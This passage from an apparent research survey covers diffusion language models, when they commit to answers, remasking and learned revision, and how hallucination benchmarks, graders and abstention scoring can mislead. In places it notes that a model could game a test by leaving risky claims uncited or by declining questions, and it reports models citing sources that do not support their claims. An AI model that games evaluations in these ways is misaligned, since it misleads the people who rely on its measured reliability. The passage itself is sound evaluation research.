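| Instruction | Answer-first responses, unrestricted | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, frontier gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format only | 15.9% | 76.9% | 82.5% |
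| Step by step | 24.5% | 74.3% | 83.2% |

Asking for reasoning made early answers more common and raised the benefit of gating from 5.6 points to 8.9. The 90% confidence interval for that 3.3-point increase is 1.5 to 5.1. An earlier set of 247 questions had given 7.7 points, but the researchers refined their analysis after examining those questions and treat the larger set as their main result.

Gating helped most where the answer had come first. With the format-only instruction, it corrected 59.5% of the errors in which the answer came first and 16.4% of the others. This difference is only suggestive, because questions that lead to early answers may differ from the rest in other ways. When the researchers asked for the answer alone, gating changed nothing, because the whole reply fitted inside the 16-position window.

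### Why a longer canvas reduces the benefit

On the competition problems of MATH-500, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first with 512 positions. The model typically fixed the answer 23% of the way through the process and the middle reasoning token at 50%. The next table gives the share of the reasoning that each model wrote after its answer under unrestricted decoding, and the accuracy points gained from gating.

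| Canvas length | LLaDA-8B | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 80%, +9.3 | 84%, +13.0 | 2%, +3.2 |
| 512 | 77%, +8.1 | 80%, +6.9 | 2%, +2.4 |
| 768 | 46%, +1.2 | not run | not run |
| 1,024 | 2%, +0.4 | 6%, +4.9 | 1%, +5.3 |

For the two LLaDA models, much of the benefit seems to come from better use of limited space. Without gating, LLaDA-8B used only about a fifth of the positions on the two shorter canvases for reasoning before it answered. It filled most of the rest afterwards, when that text could no longer affect the result. Gating raised the share used for reasoning before the answer to about 95%. On the longest canvas, the model had little left to write after the answer, and the gain from gating nearly vanished. LLaDA-8B scored 35.6% with gating and 512 positions, and 34.8% without gating and 1,024, so a longer canvas may help about as much as gating.

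This explanation doesn't fit Dream-7B, which gained even though it wrote almost nothing after its answers. Of its unrestricted responses, 54 filled all 1,024 positions, and all 54 were wrong. Without them, its gains at the three lengths fall to between 1.0 and 2.3 points, and every interval includes zero.

The results also do not support a general rule that answering later is better. Varying the window from 1 to 128 positions changed when LLaDA-8B answered, but accuracy stayed similar and was always higher than with unrestricted decoding. Gating also brought no gain on two sets of programming problems, where the answer is the whole function and has no separate explanation.

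### Delaying only the answer

Frontier gating changes the order of the entire response, so it can't isolate the effect of an early answer. Yeom and colleagues therefore turned 640 GSM8K questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. The canvas had 280 blanks for reasoning, then the words "Final answer:" and one blank for the letter.

They first let each model fill the canvas freely and recorded when it committed each token. In one condition, they then kept the answer blank until step 140, about halfway through. In the other, they kept one reasoning token blank until the same step, chosen because the model had committed it at almost the same time as the answer.

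| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed | Difference between delays (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% | +2.5 (1.1 to 4.1) |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | +2.2 (0.6 to 3.9) |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% | +13.9 (11.1 to 16.7) |

The reasoning delay serves as a control because holding back any early token changes what the model fills in next, and that alone might improve accuracy. It accounted for less than one point, even though by the researchers' measure it displaced more of the model's choices than the answer delay did. This is good evidence that the timing of the answer itself affects accuracy.

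Delaying the answer removed about a quarter of the errors for both LLaDA models and about a third for Dream. Dream also had far more errors to correct, so its large gain doesn't mean it commits to answers much more prematurely than the other models.

The result may not apply widely, because the reserved answer slot seems to have created much of the problem. LLaDA-8B filled the slot after 2% of the steps and Dream after 0.7%, compared with 23% and 42% when they wrote freely on MATH-500. The tasks also differed, but the result applies best to forms with a fixed answer field. The control matches the timing of the two tokens but not their influence, so delaying some other influential word might also help.

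### Hard answers that wait without a rule

Confidence-based filling can by itself delay an answer in which the model has low confidence. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) hid numbers in long passages of filler and asked for a calculation using them, with the answer placed before the reasoning in the output. On average, LLaDA-8B filled in the answer to a simple addition at step 10 of 256 and the answer to the hardest formula at step 203. When they forced it to write from left to right, it filled in these answers at steps 10 and 13.

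| Model and order of filling | Reasoning printed first | Answer printed first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, most confident first | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model | 91.8% | 29.4% |

The flexible order explains only part of LLaDA's advantage when the answer comes first, because LLaDA also lost much less than Qwen when it wrote from left to right. Qwen was far better when it could reason first. Delaying the answer was not enough on the hardest formula, where LLaDA got 1 of 109 problems right.

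These results seem to conflict with those of Yeom and colleagues, who found that the share of answer-first responses rose with difficulty, from 36% at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 92% at the hardest. Both findings can be true if hard problems delay the answer but delay the reasoning even more.

*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) raises a broader objection to free ordering. It compared confidence-based filling with strict left-to-right filling in diffusion models. Confidence-based filling was competitive on a single attempt, but it gained less from further attempts, and the problems it could solve were largely a subset of those that left-to-right filling could solve. This is possibly because a model that fills in the easy words first skips the hard choices in an argument, and the words around each blank then determine what can go in it.

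### Turning words back into blanks

Delaying the answer can't help once a wrong word is in place. A standard masked diffusion model is also poorly trained to detect one, because all the visible words in its training texts are correct. Uniform-state diffusion begins with random words instead of blanks, so the model learns from the start to replace wrong words. Google's Gemma Diffusion works this way, but most research on revision concerns masked models.

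Remasking turns a doubtful word back into a blank so that the model can fill it again. One such method, WINO, adds a blank copy of each position in the current block. The copy has access to the surrounding text but not directly to the word already at that position. If the model gives that word too low a probability at the copy, WINO remasks it.

In *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested WINO and two similar methods, Saber and COVER, on mathematics and programming. They compared them with Fast-dLLM, which fills every blank where the model's confidence is above a threshold and never revises. With the usual blocks of 32 tokens, none of the three was meaningfully better. WINO raised the best accuracy by an average of 0.4 points on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream, but took longer. With blocks of 128, it gained 1.3 and 1.5 points,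 but still did worse than Fast-dLLM with blocks of 32.

The main obstacle was that the model usually put the same words back. On average, 75–90% of the words that WINO removed from LLaDA's text came back unchanged, as did 80–95% of those it removed from Dream's. A more exact way of finding doubtful words needed about 14 times as many passes through the network and did no better. Removing neighbouring words as well didn't help. Frković and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the model, not the remasking rule.

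Remasking helped more when the first choices were made less carefully. Adding WINO to dUltra, a fast method that decides partly at random which blanks to fill, raised accuracy by about 3.2 points and took about two extra passes.

### Replacing a word or removing it

LLaDA2.1, a later model, was trained to correct wrong words. It replaces a word when a different one has a probability above a threshold, set at 0.5 in these tests. *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) gives an example in which the model has written "eat" medicine instead of "take" medicine. "Eat" has a probability of 0.41 and "take" 0.25, so the model keeps "eat". Yao's method blanks any word whose own probability is below 0.7, so it removes "eat" without needing a confident replacement.

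On GSM8K, blanking the doubtful words gave 91.1% accuracy, and overwriting the same kind of words gave 89.4%. With one setting for all tasks, Yao's method beat LLaDA2.1's own correction rule on 15 of 17 benchmarks, with the largest gain, 3.7 points, on a programming test. However, Yao's method needed two to three times as many passes as LLaDA2.1's rule, and extra computation can make up for a crude rule. For example, blanking words at random reached 91.3% on GSM8K with about five times as many passes as Yao's method.

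The GSM8K scores of two models without correction training barely changed (+0.08 and −0.30 points). This fits the finding by Frković and colleagues that a model without such training tends to restore the word it had before.

Some errors arise because the model fills several blanks in the same step, choosing each new word independently of the others. If "New York" and "San Francisco" are equally likely, drawing the two words separately gives a mismatched pair half the time. In *Don't Commit Alone* (Yao, 2026), the model marks the blanks it is about to fill and runs its last three layers again before choosing the words. Scores rose on five of seven benchmarks and stayed within 0.3 points on the other two. The new version also had extra training and a looser rule for overwriting words, so the second pass may not account for all of the gains.

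### Learning when to reconsider

*When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on partly filled texts that contain some of its own plausible errors. The method, PURL, teaches the model which words to change, which blanks to fill next and what to write. It also trains the model to keep words that are already correct. Without this training to keep correct words, a small model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 44.1% to 7.5% when it filled eight tokens per step.

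In a separate comparison on GSM8K, revision helped most when it was delayed. Accuracy was 19.0% with no revision, 26.5% when the model could revise at any time, 28.4% when it had to wait until 60% of the canvas was full, and 30.6% when it had to wait until 90%. Waiting for 90% instead of 60% also cut the number of changed words per response from 4.5 to 2.1. Early in the process, the model may not yet have the text that would reveal an error.

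Revision explains only part of PURL's gains. When the small model filled one token per step, it scored 55.0%, against 43.8% for the best alternative, but the average number of changed words was 0.00. That improvement must come from the training and the order of filling. Tests that kept the trained model and the method of choosing blanks the same give better evidence for revision. In those tests, turning revision on raised accuracy by 6.0 to 10.6 points for the same number of passes.

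The gains were smaller for larger models. LLaDA-8B scored 81.7% on GSM8K with PURL, compared with 77.4% with the best alternative training. Dream-7B scored 60.2% on a programming test with PURL, compared with 56.4% with the best alternative.

### Whether any of this reduces factual errors

Most of these experiments use arithmetic, puzzles or code, where text the model writes later can show that an earlier choice was wrong, as when the steps of a sum contradict its total. Writing more about a stranger won't reveal a birthday the model never learned. Yao's results include one direct test of recall, the trivia questions of TriviaQA, where remasking raised accuracy from 53.18% to 53.24%, or about 11 more correct answers out of 17,944.

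In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) directly compared factual errors in diffusion and left-to-right models. They asked questions based on Wikipedia and questions about medicines and species that don't exist. Qwen2.5 and Dream are the best-matched pair because Dream's developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, although the further training may have changed Dream's factual knowledge. In each pair below, the left-to-right model comes first.

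| Models | Wrong answers, as a share of questions answered | Invented names treated as real |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B / LLaDA-8B, base | 85.9% / 95.1% | 73.4% / 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B / Dream-7B, base | 89.1% / 92.5% | 94.1% / 98.5% |
| Llama-3-8B / LLaDA-8B, instruction-tuned | 81.2% / 94.8% | 96.3% / 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B / Dream-7B, instruction-tuned | 86.9% / 93.1% | 79.6% / 48.0% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 / LLaDA2.0-mini, instruction-tuned | 90.6% / 89.9% | 80.2% / 39.3% |

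The base diffusion models did worse on both measures. The tuned ones accepted fewer invented names, but this may not mean they were better at detecting gaps in their knowledge. Dream often refused to discuss medicines at all, and LLaDA2.0-mini relied heavily on stock phrases such as "As of now, there is no...".

Guo and Tan partly blame the models' inability to revise a word, but they didn't test remasking or learned correction. They also had the base models fill canvases of up to 1,024 positions without dividing them into blocks. The models had not been specifically trained to do this, so error rates in ordinary use may differ.

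*DynHD* (2026) and *DeMTS* (2026) train hallucination detectors on how a model's predictions change from step to step during the filling process. A program could withhold an answer when such a detector flags it, but the detector doesn't make the model's first answer more accurate.

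## Experiments that can show a bias works

An experiment can show that a new bias works as its designers intended only if some possible result would count against that claim and the unaltered model gets every other advantage the altered one had. A lower error count alone isn't enough, because a program that withholds doubtful answers would also lower it, as would any change that makes the model write less.

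### What each claim predicts

If a compression preference filters out falsehood, adding it to a model's training should reduce false statements even when the falsehoods in the training text follow a rule as simple and common as the true one. If only scattered errors become rarer, the preference filters out irregularity rather than falsehood. The score must also count every possible wrong answer, so that a model can't appear truthful merely by copying frequencies from its training text.

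If settling on an answer later reduces error, delaying the answer should help more than delaying another word for just as long. Results on school mathematics supported this prediction. If the two delays helped equally on factual questions, the timing of the answer would not explain the improvement there.

To test whether a rule resists fluent falsehood, researchers have to separate truth from style. They could write four sentences about why Mill Bridge closed: a smooth true one, a smooth false one, a clumsy true one and a clumsy false one. A good rule would make both false sentences less probable and leave the smooth true one alone. If both smooth sentences became less probable, the rule would only be penalising style. The researchers should then rewrite the documents so that the false claim becomes the true one, and check that the rule now makes the other claim less probable instead.

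Experiments on overreach need to measure what readers conclude as well as count false sentences, because the Mill Bridge report was misleading without containing any. If overreach has fallen, people who read only the model's account should draw fewer conclusions that the documents don't support, while still learning what the documents do establish. Both measures are needed because a model that simply stopped mentioning causes would reduce unsupported conclusions but leave readers unaware of causes the documents establish.

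### Fewer errors or fewer answers

Suppose a base model answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. After its developers alter it to reduce hallucination, it answers 700 of the questions, gets 530 right and 170 wrong, and declines the other 300. Its error rate falls from 40% to 17% (170/1,000) over all questions and to 24.3% (170/700) over the questions it answered, so the change looks like a success by either measure.

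But the base model had to answer every question. To let it decline 300, we can rank its 1,000 answers by confidence and keep the top 700. If those contain 175 errors, its error rate is 17.5% over all questions and 25% over answered ones. The altered model then makes only five fewer errors, which could easily be chance, and a confidence cut-off on the base model would have done nearly as well without any training.

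The result depends on how well the base model's confidence ranks its answers. A random ranking would leave about 280 errors among the 700 most confident answers, and a perfect one would leave 100. If the actual ranking left 250, the base model's error rate at the same coverage would be 35.7%, and the altered model's 24.3% would be a large improvement.

A risk-coverage curve makes this comparison at every cut-off. For n questions, the risk at coverage k/n is

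(errors among the k most confident answers) / k

The table adds some more invented results for the two models.

| Coverage | Base model, errors | Base model, risk | Altered model, errors | Altered model, risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 8.0% | 30 | 10.0% |
| 50% | 80 | 16.0% | 70 | 14.0% |
| 70% | 175 | 25.0% | 170 | 24.3% |
| 100% | 400 | 40.0% | declines 300 | – |

Because these curves cross, a hospital that acts only on the surest 30% of answers should keep the base model, while someone who needs half the questions answered should prefer the altered one. Researchers should choose the confidence measure and the cut-off using questions that aren't in the test, because a cut-off chosen on the test will look better than it is.

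Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions than its predecessor, Fable 5, on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but among the questions the model didn't get right, the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers therefore rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, which cancelled the gain in right answers. The new model was right on about half of the extra questions it answered. Anthropic reported a similar change in Mythos 5.1, which abstained less than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

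### Length, computation and scoring

Shorter answers can lower the number of errors without making any single claim more reliable. If a biography shrinks from 20 claims with four errors to 10 claims with two, the number of errors halves but the error rate stays at 20%. The rate can fall too if the model drops only the claims that were hard to get right. One control is to ask both models for the same number of claims. Another is to list in advance the facts a good answer should contain and count how many each model states correctly.

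Omissions can also increase from one version of a model to the next. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a question-answering test for coding agents, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. A test that counted only false statements could have missed this increase in omissions.

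More computation can also produce the gain. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model wrote 275 million tokens in the firm's main set of tests, compared with a median of 72.8 million for similar models, and took 44 minutes per task instead of 13. Comparing it with a typical model would therefore mix the effects of its training with the effects of writing nearly four times as much text.

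The control is the base model with the same amount of compute, used in the simplest way, such as answering several times and returning the most common answer. The total should include discarded drafts, searches and extra passes through the network. If a new decoding rule writes eight candidates and picks one, it should be compared with taking the most common of eight ordinary answers. Confidence measures also count, since checking whether ten answers agree takes ten times as much compute as writing one.

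Easier scoring is the simplest explanation to rule out, because both models can answer the same questions in the same format. That format should match the intended use, since methods that contrast a model's layers did well in multiple choice but mostly lost their gains when models wrote their own answers. The questions must also stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated AA-Omniscience in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed.

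### Graders with the same blind spots

Long answers usually need a language model as grader, and its mistakes can distort a comparison. Let e be the true share of false claims, s the share of false claims that the grader catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. The measured error rate is

e × s + (1 − e) × f

If s is 0.8 and f is 0.1 for both models, a real fall of 10 percentage points is measured as a fall of 7. Grading errors then make a real improvement look smaller, but they don't create the appearance of one when there is none.

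A grader can show an improvement that didn't happen if the altered model makes errors that the grader is worse at catching. Suppose each model makes 200 false claims, and the grader catches 90% of the clumsy ones and 60% of the fluent ones. If half of the base model's false claims are fluent, the grader finds 150. If all of the altered model's are fluent, it finds 120. The measured number of false claims falls by 20%, although the true number is the same. This is most likely when the developers used the same grader to reward the model in training.

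A second grader from another company helps, but two language models can miss the same errors. People should therefore check a random sample of claims from each model being tested, without knowing which model wrote them, and estimate s and f separately for each. They can estimate s with less work by adding known errors to some of the texts. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a grader became substantially better at finding hallucinations when it was given examples that people had labelled. These examples need updating, because a grader that has learned from older models' mistakes may miss a newer model's.

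### HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding current test for long answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, so the tested model writes three replies, in which it must cite a source for each factual claim.

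Outside programming, the grader takes five cited claims from each reply, searches the web and opens the sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

The table shows the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without web search. The last two columns cover only the questions about research papers.

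| Model | Hallucination rate, all subjects | Reference fails | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references, but many claims still went beyond what the real sources they cited supported. A checker who only confirmed that each cited paper existed would have missed most of the errors. These models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the rates are weak evidence about the best models now in use.

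Fan and colleagues sample five claims per reply and present this as a control for length. It stops long replies from dominating the score, but the control is only partial because a model that makes a few safe claims will still do well. On the legal questions, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 46.2% at low reasoning effort and 44.8% at high effort. But the sample grew from 1,184 claims to 1,454 because fewer replies fell short of five, so the number of hallucinated claims in it rose from about 547 to 651.

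The grader extracts only claims that come with a reference, so a model could also lower its rate by leaving its riskiest claims uncited. On about 120 claims about research papers, the grader agreed with people 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Differences of a few points between models could therefore come from the grader, GPT-5-mini, which is related to several of the models it graded.

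When asked follow-up questions, models repeated between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from their first reply. This is a form of snowballing that single questions can't reveal, and a remedy for premature commitment should reduce it.

Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and papers and some about invented ones. The models tended to decline questions about invented works but guess at answers about obscure ones. A test that uses only made-up names may therefore make a model look more cautious than it is with real people and events.

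### AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA

AA-Omniscience tests short factual answers and keeps a record of abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate has an unusual denominator:

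wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate leaves out right answers, so it isn't the chance that an answer is false. In the example with 1,000 questions, the base model's rate is 400/400, or 100%, although 60% of its answers are right. The altered model's rate is 170/470, or 36%, and the base model's rate with a confidence cut-off is 175/475, or 37%.

According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%, both at maximum effort. Astra ranks second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra got 65% of the questions right, a 59% hallucination rate would mean it got about 21% of all questions wrong.

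Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54 for the Carbon version of Gemini 4. That net score is the highest on the page, which predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. The two figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one.

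The comparison doesn't show which model is better at recognising its own errors, because Carbon answered fewer questions and Fable 5.1 might have made just as few errors on its most confident answers. Only a risk-coverage curve could settle that. Another version, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was at most 46, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

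The net score deducts one point per error, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. A model that follows this rule well will still have a high hallucination rate if it often answers when it is only 60% likely to be correct. To test how well a model decides when to answer, researchers should state the penalty in the prompt, as open-rubric scoring requires, and try more than one penalty.

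AA-Omniscience has a good check against leaked questions. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so models don't seem to have gained much from seeing the public ones.

The original SimpleQA is now too easy for models that can search the web. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search, and about 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong. Developers still use a cleaned-up version, SimpleQA Verified, without search. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists it alongside AA-Omniscience and a harder internal set, 100Q-Hard. On 100Q-Hard, the model got 60.1% right, was unsure on 12.9% and got 27% wrong. Anthropic also scores these tests by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, so a developer can no longer improve the score just by making a model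 guess more.

### Overreach in long accounts

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA use short answers, which leave little room for a misleading story, so neither can detect narrative overreach. HalluHard detects some of it, when a cited claim goes beyond what its source supports. But correctly cited claims can still mislead together if the model leaves out an important result.

Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, comes closer. Its latest version has 120 private tasks and checks each finished document against the source files. Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. The test therefore penalises false claims in long documents, but it would penalise an implied cause or a missing result only if the graders' instructions covered it.

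The strongest current models still overreach in long work. Anthropic had expert teams use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, on research problems, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). According to the company's system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model cited papers with only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

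Zyskind found the opposite error, in which models made unstudied questions sound partly studied. A fair test needs both new and old ideas, because a test with only one kind would reward a model for giving the same answer every time. For the same reason, a test of causal claims needs some cases where the evidence does establish the cause.

### A study that changes only the timing

A masked diffusion model would allow a direct test of late settling, because researchers can decide when it fills a given blank. The study could use about 1,100 case files like the one on Mill Bridge, all invented so that the model can't have seen them in training. The documents establish a cause in half of the files, while in the rest a dramatic earlier event suggests a cause but the documents don't establish one.

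For each file, the model would write an account of the event and fill in two short fields, one for the cause and one for the date. Each field takes a single letter from a list, and the list of causes includes "not established". The model would do this three times, with 100 steps each time:

1. It fills both fields at step 10.
2. It fills the date at step 10 and the cause at step 90.
3. It fills the cause at step 10 and the date at step 90.

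All versions use the same model, instructions, available space and number of steps. The third version shows how much of any gain comes from delaying a field, regardless of which one.

The researchers would then measure factual error, coverage and unsupported links. Factual error is the share of statements in the account that the file contradicts, together with the share of wrong causes. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model names a cause, and a risk-coverage curve would compare the versions at equal coverage. To measure unsupported links, people would read the account with the cause field hidden and write down what they think caused the event. Each person would see only one version of a case, without knowing which. The researchers should also count how many of the file's main findings appear in each account, in case the later answer merely makes the accounts shorter.

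Suppose the delay removes an unsupported link from 11% of the accounts and adds one to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need about 530 files without an established cause, and therefore around 1,100 in all.

Late settling would pass if the second version had fewer factual errors than the other two at equal coverage, and readers drew fewer unsupported links without missing the established causes. If the errors fell but the unsupported links didn't, the delay would have made the answer more accurate without improving the narrative around it. If readers drew fewer unsupported links but also missed more of the established causes, the model would only have become vaguer.

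A positive result would apply to diffusion models first. In an ordinary left-to-right model, moving the answer also changes the text before it, so the same comparison couldn't isolate the effect of timing.
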